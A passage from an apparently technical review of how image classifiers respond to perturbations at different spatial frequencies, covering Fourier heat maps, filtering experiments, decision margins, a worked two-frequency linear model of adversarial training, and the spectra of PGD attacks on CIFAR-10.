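A second test uses random noise from a limited band of frequencies. For each channel of each CIFAR-10 test image, Yin and colleagues drew independent Gaussian noise, passed it through a low-pass or high-pass filter, and rescaled the result to a norm of 8, so that the noise had the same energy whatever the width of the band. A norm of 8 is large, and typically changes each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

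The narrowest low-frequency noise had a bandwidth of 3, meaning it filled a three-by-three square of cells around the zero frequency. This square contains a uniform shift and waves with at most one cycle in each direction. On images with this noise, the natural network had less than half the error rate of the two specially trained networks, but the specially trained networks did far better on images with high-frequency noise.

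The low-frequency result is weaker evidence than it seems because the natural network already has a lower error rate on clean images, at 29% of the adversarially trained network's rate and 59% of the rate with Gaussian augmentation. A ratio below one half therefore implies some weakness beyond this gap in the network with Gaussian augmentation, but does not by itself imply any in the adversarially trained one.

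Researchers have since applied similar tests to models that answer questions about images. *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) kept the size of the noise constant across bands, as Yin and colleagues did. Two versions of InternVL3 lost the most accuracy when the noise was in the bands where they had been most sensitive to contrast in a separate test. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) found that noise changed about half of the answers whether it was low-frequency, high-frequency or unfiltered, and concluded that low frequencies do not dominate. However, the paper's formula does not rescale the noise after filtering, so the noise may not have had equal energy in each band.

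### Filtered images and filter front ends

Other experiments remove frequencies instead of disturbing them. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet networks on filtered images, and accuracy fell much faster as they removed low frequencies than as they removed high ones. From this, they suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* reports a version of this experiment in which ResNet-50 networks were each trained on one frequency band of CIFAR-10 and tested on unfiltered images. Accuracy was 86.6% after training on frequencies up to 5 cycles, 33.8% for 5 to 10 cycles, and 15.3% for 10 cycles and above. The last figure is compatible with the roughly 50% that Yin and colleagues' ImageNet networks reached on high-pass filtered pictures, because the CIFAR-10 test images contained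 strong low frequencies that were absent from the training images.

Yin and colleagues also trained networks with a filter permanently in front of them, which they call a front end. The low-pass front end keeps waves with up to 7 cycles in each direction on CIFAR-10 and up to 22 on ImageNet. The high-pass front end is much milder, deleting only the waves with no cycles in at least one direction. These make up 63 of the 1,024 cells on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 1% on ImageNet. They include the average brightness, but also fine stripes that run exactly horizontally or vertically. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five severities and over fifteen corruptions for CIFAR-10 and twelve for ImageNet.

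| Test images | CIFAR-10, no filter | CIFAR-10, low-pass | CIFAR-10, high-pass | ImageNet, no filter | ImageNet, low-pass | ImageNet, high-pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 92.4 | 93.8 | 76.2 | 70.8 | 75.0 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 74.5 | 53.7 | 42.9 | 48.9 | 38.4 |
| Impulse noise | 54.3 | 60.0 | 36.2 | 42.1 | 47.4 | 37.4 |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 87.7 | 47.4 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 34.6 |
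| Defocus blur | 84.6 | 90.6 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 58.0 | 44.1 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 81.9 | 88.1 | 57.2 | 40.3 | 64.6 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 69.2 | 78.1 | 44.5 | 34.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | 77.3 | 83.0 | 67.5 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 47.9 |

The low-pass front end reproduces the trade-off between robustness to noise and robustness to fog without any noise or adversarial examples in training. On CIFAR-10 it lowers accuracy by 8.1 points on fog and 13.1 on contrast, but by only 3.9 on clean images. On ImageNet it lowers accuracy by 16.8 points on fog, 9.8 on contrast and 5.4 on clean images. Removing fine detail is therefore enough to make a network worse in fog and at low contrast, which is the best support in these experiments for the frequency explanation.

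The same figures show that a low-frequency bias does not explain the whole benefit of Gaussian augmentation. The low-pass front end removes about 78% of the energy of pixel noise on CIFAR-10 and 96% on ImageNet. Yet accuracy on shot noise with the front end is 74.5% on CIFAR-10 and 48.9% on ImageNet, compared with 92.3% and 68.2% with Gaussian augmentation. Training on noise must also make a network more tolerant of the noise that remains at low frequencies.

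On CIFAR-10, the high-pass front end reduces accuracy on every corruption, most on noise and blur. On ImageNet, it raises accuracy by 7.4 points on fog and 4.6 on contrast, although Yin and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 pattern as the general result. These gains may occur because deleting the average brightness also deletes the uniform part of the haze.

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* comes closer to measuring which frequencies an ordinary classifier relies on, because it low-pass filters only the test images. The filter keeps all frequencies up to a given radius, measured in cycles. The ImageNet networks classify only 25 of the ImageNet classes. Adversarial training uses an ℓ2 budget of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 3 on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

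| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | Radius 11 | Radius 7 | Radius 5 | ImageNet subset, clean | Radius 37 | Radius 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9 | 78.1 | 24.9 | 18.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 54.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5 | 84.4 | 32.4 | 19.5 | 84.8 | 74.6 | 36.7 |
| Adversarial | 81.6 | 80.2 | 76.1 | 67.5 | 81.8 | 75.8 | 54.3 |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training greatly reduces reliance on fine detail, while Gaussian augmentation reduces it only a little. On the ImageNet subset, the adversarially trained network differs little from the standard one, and the network trained with Gaussian augmentation loses the most accuracy of the three at a radius of 20. The two methods therefore don't make networks rely on low frequencies in the same way, although their heat maps on CIFAR-10 look alike.

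Filtering images only at test time is an imperfect way to measure which frequencies a network relies on. A network trained on sharp images may misclassify one without fine detail simply because it is unfamiliar. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020), a DenseNet trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images classified only 27.5% of low-pass filtered images correctly. The same architecture trained on low-pass filtered images scored 88.5% on filtered images and 89.7% on the unfiltered originals. The filtered images contained nearly all the information needed for the task, but the first network had learned to distinguish classes partly by their high frequencies.

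### Why convolutional networks are sensitive to single waves

Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, give a mathematical reason to test networks with single waves. A convolutional layer computes the same weighted sum of neighbouring pixels at every position. If the image wraps around at its edges, a wave that enters the layer therefore comes out as the same wave, with a different strength and phase. This also holds for a stack of layers with no nonlinear step between them. For such a stack, some single wave, with some mixture of colours, changes the output at least as much as any other input change of the same size. Tsuzuku and Sato prove this with singular vectors, the directions that a linear map stretches independently of one another.

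Many networks also skip positions as they process an image, and this mixes frequencies. If a layer keeps only every second pixel of a 32-pixel row, cosine waves with 3 and 13 cycles have identical values at the 16 pixels that remain. The most sensitive direction may then combine a few waves. The theorem also does not cover the nonlinear steps in real networks, so Tsuzuku and Sato use it only to motivate experiments.

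The experiments added a single wave to every image and measured the fool ratio, the share of images for which the network's answer changed. No pixel could change by more than 10/255 for CIFAR-10 or 20/255 for the ImageNet heat maps. On CIFAR-10, the most damaging frequency changed 51% to 82% of the answers of four convolutional networks, compared with 5% to 8% for random noise within the same limit. On ImageNet, a single wave at 20/255 changed 62% to 76% of the answers of four architectures. The ImageNet networks were most sensitive to middle frequencies and relatively robust to high ones.

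Changing a single pixel, even by the full brightness range, almost never fooled the networks. A network without convolutional layers had no comparable weak spots on most datasets. These results support the view that waves are an effective attack because of the networks' architecture. The fool ratio measures only how sensitive a network is to a frequency, not whether the network gets useful information from it.

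### Distance to the decision boundary

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the training data determine which frequencies a network is sensitive to. They measured the margin, the smallest change that alters the network's answer, within one group of frequencies at a time. For an image $x$, a classifier $F$ and a set $S$ of permitted directions, the smallest change is

$$\delta_S(x) = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\delta \in S}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(x+\delta)\neq F(x),$$

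and the margin is its length. The sets come from the discrete cosine transform, a close relative of the Fourier transform that uses only cosine waves. A small margin means high sensitivity. Unlike the heat map, this method searches for the most harmful combination of waves in each group, with an attack called DeepFool.

Standard ImageNet networks have small margins at low frequencies and large ones at high frequencies. On CIFAR-10, the margins are much more even across frequencies. To test whether the architecture causes this pattern, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped the low and high frequencies in every image and trained new networks on the results. The swapped images look meaningless to people, but a ResNet-50 reached 68.1% accuracy on the swapped ImageNet, compared with 76.2% on the original. Its small margins moved to the high frequencies, which now held the information from the low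 ones. This finding is compatible with Tsuzuku and Sato's, because the architecture may make networks sensitive to waves in general while the data determine which waves matter.

The margin measures a network's sensitivity to a frequency band, and the training experiments connect it to the network's reliance on that band. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the high frequencies from the CIFAR-10 training images, the networks' margins at those frequencies became much larger. Training a network on ordinary images and then for a few more epochs on low-pass images had the same effect. The researchers conclude that a network forms decision boundaries only along directions in which it has found useful features. But a frequency band can be informative even where the margin is large. Standard networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, have large margins at high frequencies, yet a network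 trained on high-pass filtered digits reached 98.7% accuracy on them.

Adversarial training with an ℓ2 budget significantly increased margins on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most of all at high frequencies. This can be consistent with the weakness the heat map shows at the lowest frequencies, because the margin is the size of the smallest change that causes an error, while the heat map records the effect of a large change of fixed size. An adversarially trained network may well need a larger low-frequency attack than a standard one to make its first error, and still make more errors in dense fog. The lowest group of cosines on CIFAR-10 also extends to about 3.5 cycles in each direction, so measuring its margin could miss a weakness confined to one cycle or less.

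### Sensitivity from gradients

*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* measures sensitivity without adding any perturbation. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows how quickly the loss rises as each pixel changes. Because the Fourier transform is only a change of coordinates, the transform of this gradient shows how quickly the loss responds to each wave. Let $G(u,v)$ be the transformed gradient and $r(u,v)$ the distance of a frequency from the zero frequency, rounded to a whole number. The sensitivity to band $k$ is

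$$P_k = \frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k} |G(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge 1} |G(u,v)|^2},$$

averaged over 1,000 images. The method needs no choice of norm, but it describes only the response to very small changes.

By this measure, standard networks are most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to middle frequencies on ImageNet, and to low frequencies on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Sensitivity on ImageNet also varies with architecture. Inception v3 is more sensitive to low frequencies, and a vision transformer is more sensitive to middle and high ones. Adversarially trained networks are most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. Gaussian augmentation shifts sensitivity slightly towards low frequencies, much less than in Yin and colleagues' heat maps.

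$P_k$ is a share of the total, so it cannot show whether training has made a network more sensitive to a band in absolute terms. Suppose a standard network's gradient has a power of 10 at low frequencies and 90 at high ones, and adversarial training reduces these to 4 and 1. The low-frequency share rises from 10% to 80%, although the network has become less sensitive at both ends. The shares also depend on how many waves a band contains. A ring at radius 10 has roughly ten times as many waves as a ring at radius 1, so a gradient with equal power in every wave would have larger shares at high frequencies.

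### Limits of the heat map

A heat map depends on the norm of the added wave. On ImageNet, some waves reduce accuracy to below 30% at a norm of 15.7 and below 10% at 24. At a norm of 40, the error rate is at least 95% over a large area around the centre, which hides any differences within that area. At a very small norm, every cell would show the error rate on clean images. A fixed norm is also a larger change at high frequencies than at low ones, relative to what the picture contains at each frequency. The contrast of photographs falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency, so a wave of 14 cycles is about 14 times larger in this relative sense than a wave of one cycle.

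Because each wave is added with a random sign, the heat map measures average behaviour. In a linear classifier with two classes, a wave moves an image towards the wrong answer with one sign and away from it with the other. An attacker would always choose the harmful sign, so a test with random signs finds only about half of the images that the wave could flip. Yin and colleagues therefore expect that a search would easily find low-frequency errors in the natural network, even though it does well at these frequencies on the map.

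Each cell also covers only one wave, but harmful effects can add up across waves. Suppose a linear classifier gives the same weight $w$ to each of 100 waves. A perturbation of norm $v$ in one wave shifts the output by $wv$. Spreading the same norm over all 100 puts $v/10$ into each and, with the right signs, shifts the output by $10wv$. A classifier could therefore tolerate each wave in the heat map alone and still fail against a combination with a tenth of the norm. The search by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues allows for such combinations within a group of frequencies. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (2024) addresses the same problem when measuring how much a model relies on each band. It gives each band a Shapley value, which averages the band's contribution over all combinations of the other bands.

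The map also covers few phases, because it tests each wave in only two positions, with light and dark stripes exchanged. The waves in a real corruption have a particular arrangement of phases. Lowering the contrast, for example, adds a faint negative of the picture, so each added wave is exactly out of phase with one already there. The map's test waves do not reproduce this, because their signs are random and their phases are unrelated to the picture. Fog also has structure that its spectrum does not capture. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same average spectrum as fog, the network's heat map improved at low frequencies, but its accuracy in fog fell.

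Averaging the map into a single score loses the information about low frequencies. *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) computes the drop in performance for each cell of a CIFAR-10 heat map and reports the mean over all cells as a measure of robustness. The nine cells of the narrowest low-frequency band have less than 1% of the weight in that mean, and most of the other cells are at high frequencies, so a network could become much worse at the low frequencies in the middle of the map and still get a better score.

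## A two-frequency classifier worked through

Training a network against Gaussian noise or an adversary with a pixel budget makes it tolerate high-frequency changes better and some low-frequency changes worse, even though neither the noise nor the adversary targets a particular frequency. A linear classifier with two inputs is enough to show how this can happen. The model below is an illustration, not a published result, though most of its mathematics is similar to published work.

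### Weights and accuracies

Suppose a classifier receives only two numbers for each picture, the strength $x_1$ of a low-frequency wave and the strength $x_2$ of a high-frequency wave. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Within each class, the two strengths are independent Gaussians, each with mean $y\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. For the low frequency $\mu = s = 10$, and for the high frequency $\mu = s = 0.1$.

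The low frequency is a hundred times stronger than the high one, which exaggerates the slope of a real photograph's spectrum, but the two are equally informative. A classifier that used only the sign of $x_1$ would be right 84% of the time, as would one that used only the sign of $x_2$.

A linear classifier answers with the sign of $w\cdot x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. With $\Sigma$ for the matrix that has the two variances on its diagonal, its accuracy is

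$$\Phi\left(\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}\right).$$

The best weights are $w=\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, which divides each mean by its variance. This gives 10/100 = 0.1 for the low frequency and 0.1/0.01 = 10 for the high frequency. The high-frequency signal is a hundred times weaker, so its weight must be a hundred times larger for the two to contribute equally.

Adding independent noise of variance 1 to each wave in the training images raises the variances from 100 and 0.01 to 101 and 1.01. The best weights become 10/101 and 0.1/1.01, both about 0.099. The noise is much smaller than the low-frequency signal but much larger than the high-frequency one. The table compares the two classifiers under shifts that always point away from the correct label.

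| Test images | Standard weights (0.1, 10) | Noise-trained weights (0.099, 0.099) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92% | 84% |
| Noise of variance 1 | 58% | 84% |
| High frequency shifted by 0.3 | 24% | 84% |
| Low frequency shifted by 10 | 76% | 50% |

The low-frequency shift reduces the noise-trained classifier to guessing because training with noise has nearly eliminated the high-frequency contribution to its score. The classifier's low-frequency weight has hardly changed. In the standard classifier, each frequency adds 1 on average to the score in favour of the correct label. A shift of 10 cancels the low-frequency contribution, but the high-frequency one still supports the correct label. In the noise-trained classifier, the low frequency adds 0.99 on average and the high frequency adds 0.0099. The same shift cancels the low-frequency contribution, and the high-frequency one is too small to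 matter.

Multiplying both weights by the same positive number would not change any decision, so comparing their absolute sizes requires a common scale. Here both sets of weights are on the log-odds scale, which expresses how strongly the measurements favour one label over the other. The low frequency's share of the squared gradient rises from 0.01% to 50%, even though its absolute weight falls slightly.

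Filtering would also be a poor guide to what this classifier relies on. Deleting the high frequency lowers the standard classifier's accuracy from 92% to 84% and hardly affects the noise-trained one. Deleting the low frequency does less harm than shifting it. Both classifiers still reach 84%, because the deletion removes the low-frequency scatter along with the signal, and even a tiny high-frequency weight can then decide the answer.

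Fog does not depend on the label, so it would not always push an image towards the wrong class. If the shift of 10 has the same direction for every image, it hurts one class and helps the other, and accuracy is 87% for the standard classifier and 74% for the noise-trained one. With a high-frequency shift of 0.3 in a constant direction, the standard classifier gets 62% and the noise-trained one 84%. The noise-trained classifier is still worse under fog and better under the high-frequency shift, but the trade-off is smaller than in the table.

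### An adversary with an ℓ2 budget

Now let an adversary change each image by any $\delta$ of Euclidean length at most ε. The most harmful change to a linear classifier points along $w$, against the label, and lowers the score for the correct answer by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$. Accuracy under attack is therefore $\Phi$ of

$$\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}}.$$

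*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) derives this expression for a general class of budgets and proves that no nonlinear classifier can do better on two Gaussian classes of this kind. To find the best weights, set the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero. This gives

$$\mu-\varepsilon\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert}=a\,\Sigma w, \qquad a=\frac{w\cdot\mu-\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert}{w^\top\Sigma w}.$$

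Since the length of $w$ does not affect any decision, one can choose it so that $a=1$. Moving the second term to the right and writing λ for $\varepsilon/\lVert w\rVert$ gives

$$w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu, \qquad \varepsilon=\lambda\,\lVert(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\mu\rVert.$$

These are the weights from training on noise of variance $\lambda$. Both methods penalise the length of $w$ regardless of frequency, because independent noise adds a variance of $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the score and the adversary subtracts $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert$ from the score. *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2011) connects the two methods differently, by replacing each training point with a Gaussian cloud and letting an adversary choose the cloud's shape within a limit on total variance. The worst cloud has all its variance along $w$.

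With λ = 1, the formula gives ε = 0.14, so training against an ℓ2 adversary with this budget produces exactly the noise-trained classifier. Noise of variance 1 in each of two waves has a typical length of about 1.41, ten times the adversary's budget. It takes larger noise to have the same effect because most random changes do not point in the most harmful direction. The next table shows the optimal classifier as the budget grows, again with shifts of 0.3 and 10 against the label.

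| Budget ε | Equivalent noise variance λ | Low weight | High weight | Clean | High shift | Low shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 10 | 92% | 24% | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.100 | 5.0 | 91% | 50% | 67% |
| 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.91 | 86% | 79% | 54% |
| 0.14 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 84% | 84% | 50% |

A budget of 0.05 lowers accuracy by one point on clean inputs and nine under the low-frequency shift. When both frequencies support the right answer, losing some of the weaker signal does little harm. Kireev and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, where training with a small radius lowered accuracy by about one point on clean images and eleven in fog. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor indicator of the loss in fog.

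*Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) gives a formula that also covers other budgets. The optimal weights are $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu-z)$, where $z$ is the permitted change that brings the two classes closest together, measured in units of their scatter. For ε = 0.14 in the two-frequency model, $z$ is 0.099 in both waves. Subtracting $z$ removes 1% of the low-frequency mean and 99% of the high-frequency mean.

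The closest published relative of the λ formula is a theorem by Ilyas and colleagues about fitting two Gaussian classes under an ℓ2 adversary. They minimise a likelihood loss instead of the error rate, and only cover budgets below some limit. The adversary leaves the learned mean unchanged but replaces each variance $s^2$ with

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2+c+\sqrt{c\,s^2+\tfrac{1}{4}s^4},$$

where $c$ grows with the budget. This adds about $c$ to a very small variance and about $2c$ to a very large one, so the effect is close to that of adding the same noise everywhere, but not identical.

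The trade-off depends on a mismatch between the adversary's budget and the data's scatter. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* shows that if the budget in each direction is proportional to the scatter in that direction, the same classifier is optimal for every budget. In the two-frequency model, such an adversary could move the low frequency a hundred times further than the high one, and training against it would leave the weights at 0.1 and 10. The trade-off also disappears under an ℓ2 budget if the classes differ only along one direction of scatter. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020) finds, in a case of this kind, that the adversary does not change the direction of the best weights.

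The weights also determine the direction of an attack, since the most damaging ℓ2 perturbation points along $w$. Against the standard classifier, 99.99% of the perturbation's energy is at the high frequency, compared with half against the noise-trained one. Robust training also moves perturbations towards low frequencies in real networks, though *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that their spectrum depends on the dataset as well as the model.

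### An ℓ∞ budget

Most adversarial training uses an ℓ∞ budget, under which the worst change moves every pixel by ε against the sign of its weight. This lowers the score by $\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the pixel weights. Unlike Euclidean length, this sum does not split into separate contributions from each frequency.

For example, let the low frequency be the uniform pattern and the high one a checkerboard, on a picture with $n$ pixels. Scale both patterns to length 1 and give them the weights $a$ and $b$. Half of the pixels then have the weight $(a+b)/\sqrt n$ and the other half $(a-b)/\sqrt n$, so the penalty is

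$$\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1=\varepsilon\sqrt n\,\max(|a|,|b|).$$

Under the ℓ∞ adversary, the penalty depends only on the larger of the two weights. With the two-frequency model's numbers, raising $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ from 0 to 0.099 lowers the optimal high-frequency weight from 10 to 0.1 and leaves the low-frequency weight at 0.1. The weights then stay equal for all larger budgets at which any classifier can beat guessing. Under the ℓ2 adversary, the optimal high-frequency weight can fall below the low-frequency one, and at ε = 0.91 it is only about a ninth as large.

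In this example, an ℓ∞ adversary also produces the noise-trained classifier, but in a different way, and the exact result is specific to these two patterns. With thousands of waves, the penalty depends on how their peaks and troughs line up across the pixels, so we cannot simply replace the ℓ2 budget in the λ formula with an ℓ∞ budget.

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) analyse the ℓ∞ case for Gaussian classes in general in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*. With balanced classes, the optimal robust classifier is the same as the optimal standard one only if the means of all the pixels that the standard classifier uses have the same absolute value, and that value is at least ε. They consider this symmetry unimaginable in practice.

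However, they also prove that for small budgets the robust optimum loses clean accuracy only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. This result applies to the best possible classifier for a known distribution, so the much larger losses of real networks may come partly from limited data or from the training method. The theorem does not cover accuracy after a low-frequency shift, which can fall much faster, as it does in the two-frequency model.

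Under an ℓ∞ budget, robustness depends on the signal's strength in each pixel. Dan and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy without an adversary. In the first, the class difference is spread evenly over all coordinates, and in the second, it lies in a single coordinate. If the budget equals the evenly spread signal's size in each coordinate, no classifier can beat guessing on the first problem, but the second remains almost perfectly solvable when there are many coordinates. A wave normally covers the whole picture whatever its frequency, so high frequencies are vulnerable because their signals are faint, not because they are more spread out than low ones.

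### The budget and the signal on CIFAR-10

At ε = 8/255, the longest possible change to a CIFAR-10 image moves all 3,072 values by ε and has a Euclidean length of $(8/255)\sqrt{3072}=1.74$. The adversary can put nearly all of this length into any one frequency by changing each pixel by +ε or −ε to match the sign of the wave there. For the uniform pattern or a checkerboard, the whole 1.74 falls on the chosen frequency. For other waves, the best choice of phase puts at least 90% of the length there, or 1.57. The adversary's budget is therefore nearly the same for all frequencies.

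The photograph's own content is spread very unevenly across frequencies. Kireev and colleagues' figures for the most severe contrast change imply that a typical CIFAR-10 image differs from its own average brightness by a length of about 11.2. If contrast falls in inverse proportion to frequency, a one-cycle wave has a typical length of about 3.5 and a ten-cycle wave about 0.35. An adversary who uses the entire budget on one wave can cancel only about half of the one-cycle wave but can reverse the ten-cycle wave several times over.

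These figures describe all of an image's content, but only the part that differs between classes helps a classifier. The two-frequency model assumes that this class signal shrinks with frequency at the same rate as the rest of the content. If fine detail carried an unusually strong class signal, adversarial training would be less likely to make the classifier ignore it.

The benchmark corruptions are much larger than the budget. Even the mildest contrast change is on average 1.6 times as long as the longest permitted perturbation, and the most severe is 5.5 times as long. The waves and band-limited noise in Yin and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests also exceed the budget, so training within it gives no guarantee against any of these changes. This explains why low-frequency robustness need not improve, but explaining why it gets worse requires something like the loss of the second source of evidence.

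### Contrast and real fog

The model cannot explain the measured losses under reduced contrast. If both inputs are scaled by a factor $k > 0$, the score becomes $k\,(w\cdot x)$, which has the same sign, so each classifier gives the same answer at any contrast above zero.

A constant term in the score would change this. Suppose three quarters of the images have the label +1. The optimal classifier then adds $\tfrac12\ln 3$, about 0.55, to the score, and Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues show that the robust optimum adds the same constant. Reducing contrast shrinks the evidence from the image but not the constant, so more images get the common label. At a quarter of the original contrast, accuracy on the rarer class falls from 85% to 44% with the standard weights and from 68% to 11% with the noise-trained weights, which gave weaker evidence even at the original contrast.

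CIFAR-10's classes are equally common, so this constant should not arise there. But neural networks normally contain many constants in their internal layers, and weaker evidence might make them vulnerable in a similar way. The two-frequency model provides no evidence for this conjecture, which is close to the earlier suggestion that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore faint patterns.

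Fog fits the model better because it adds something to the picture, but one of the model's predictions fails here too. In the model, training with noise of variance 100 at the low frequency alone gives weights of 0.05 and 10, and raises accuracy under the low-frequency shift from 76% to 81%. Training on low-frequency noise should therefore protect against fog, but when Yin and colleagues trained on fog-like noise, accuracy on the most severe fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. Since real fog also washes out the original picture, the model explains at most the damage from the false low-frequency evidence that fog adds.

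### Fourier budgets and convolutional networks

The two-frequency classifier has no architecture, but image networks mostly consist of convolutions. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (Faghri, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) proves what ordinary training does in a much simplified convolutional network. The network has one convolutional layer, whose filter can be as wide as the input, and one linear output layer, with no nonlinear steps. It computes a linear function $w\cdot x$, but gradient descent adjusts the two layers rather than $w$ directly.

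The proof combines two known results. When many linear classifiers separate the training data perfectly, gradient descent has to end up at one of them. Gunasekar and colleagues had shown that for this network it approaches the direction of the classifier that solves

$$\min_w \lVert\mathcal F(w)\rVert_1 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)\ge 1 \text{ for every training image } i.$$

Here $\mathcal F$ is the Fourier transform, and the norm is the sum of the magnitudes of all frequencies in $w$. The other result comes from robust optimisation. It states that the separating classifier with the smallest norm of one kind tolerates the largest perturbations, measured in the corresponding dual norm. The dual of a sum of Fourier magnitudes is the largest single Fourier magnitude. Without any adversarial training, the network therefore becomes as robust as a linear classifier can be on its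 training images to perturbations with

$$\lVert\mathcal F(\delta)\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

which may change every frequency at once, each by up to ε.

This budget is the same for all frequencies, and Faghri and colleagues note that their result "does not distinguish between low and high frequencies". Which frequencies the network uses depends on the data. If the two classes in the two-frequency model had no scatter, every image would lie at (10, 0.1) or (−10, −0.1). The separating weights with the smallest sum would then be 0.1 on the low frequency and 0 on the high one, so even ordinary training would ignore fine detail. With scatter, the classes overlap and the theorem no longer applies, so it cannot explain why standard networks use high frequencies. It is consistent, however, with the view that they do so when low frequencies alone do not separate the classes.

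The proof requires perfectly separable data, a particular loss function and conditions on the step size and convergence. For deeper linear networks, the theorem guarantees only a point where the relevant measure of $w$ has no downward slope, which may not be the minimum. In tests on synthetic data, a two-layer network approached the predicted robustness, but slowly. Faghri (2022) returns to this gap in convergence in a separate section of *Training Efficiency and Robustness in Deep Learning*.

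Robustness to this budget is also weak evidence of robustness to fog. If the transform is scaled to preserve lengths, a Fourier budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 allows changes up to a length of 1.74, the same as the pixel budget. But it limits any single wave to a length of about 0.08, while the pixel budget lets any single wave reach at least 1.57. Fog's change to an image is concentrated at low frequencies, so it falls far outside the Fourier budget.

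Faghri and colleagues used the budget to build an attack on real, nonlinear networks. At each step, the attack takes the Fourier transform of the loss gradient, sets the magnitude of every frequency to ε while keeping its phase, and adds the result to the image. It could fool a standard CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 when restricted to high frequencies, but failed at that strength with low frequencies, so they used 50/255 for those. The standard weights of 0.1 and 10 would lead one to expect a difference in this direction.

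They also attacked leading defences from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust networks. Networks trained only to withstand corruptions tolerated Fourier perturbations about as large as adversarially trained networks did, and nearly all of them failed completely at 20/255. Robustness to perturbations limited per pixel evidently does not carry over to perturbations limited per frequency.

The filters in practical networks are usually only a few pixels wide, unlike those in the theorem. By the Fourier uncertainty principle, a filter confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples* (2020) argues that this limit is one of the root causes of high-frequency adversarial perturbations. In its experiments, vision transformers, which do not depend on local convolutions in the same way, had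 a much weaker high-frequency bias but were no less vulnerable to attack overall.

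## Adversarial perturbations by frequency on CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet and ImageNet

In the two-frequency model, robust training moves the most damaging perturbation from high frequencies towards low ones. Attacks on real CIFAR-10 networks show a similar shift. On larger photographs, ordinarily trained networks are already most vulnerable at low or middle frequencies, and published results conflict on whether adversarial training protects them at those frequencies.

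### The spectrum of a PGD attack

Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every CIFAR-10 test image and took the Fourier transform of the difference between the altered and original images. They averaged the magnitudes over the images the network misclassified. Perturbations against the naturally trained network had about the same strength at every frequency, so, like pixel noise, they are high-frequency relative to a photograph. Perturbations against the adversarially trained network lay mostly at low frequencies, and their spectrum resembled that of the photographs.

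Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, found a similarly even spectrum for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network using a different attack. The ℓ∞ budget contributes to this evenness because, at each step, PGD uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, which turns a smooth wave into a square one with about a fifth of its energy at higher frequencies. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, note that an ℓ∞ attack aimed at low frequencies therefore also changes some high ones. But the sign step cannot explain the contrast between the two networks, because Yin and colleagues attacked both with PGD.

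Yin and colleagues also suggest a link with feature visualisation, in which researchers alter an image to activate part of a network as strongly as possible. Restricting the alterations to low frequencies can make the pictures more recognisable. A bias towards low frequencies may also explain why the gradients of adversarially trained networks often look meaningful to people.

### Why low-pass filtering is not a defence

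Several groups proposed JPEG compression as a defence because it removes high frequencies, where perturbations of an ordinary network contain a lot of energy, but it failed. Yin and colleagues attribute the failure to the ordinary network's weakness at nearly every frequency, which lets an attacker find plenty of errors below the cut-off.

The low-pass front end for CIFAR-10 shortens a perturbation with an even spectrum from the maximum length of 1.74 to about 0.8. An attacker who knows about the filter can instead put a length of at least 1.57 into a single wave below the cut-off.

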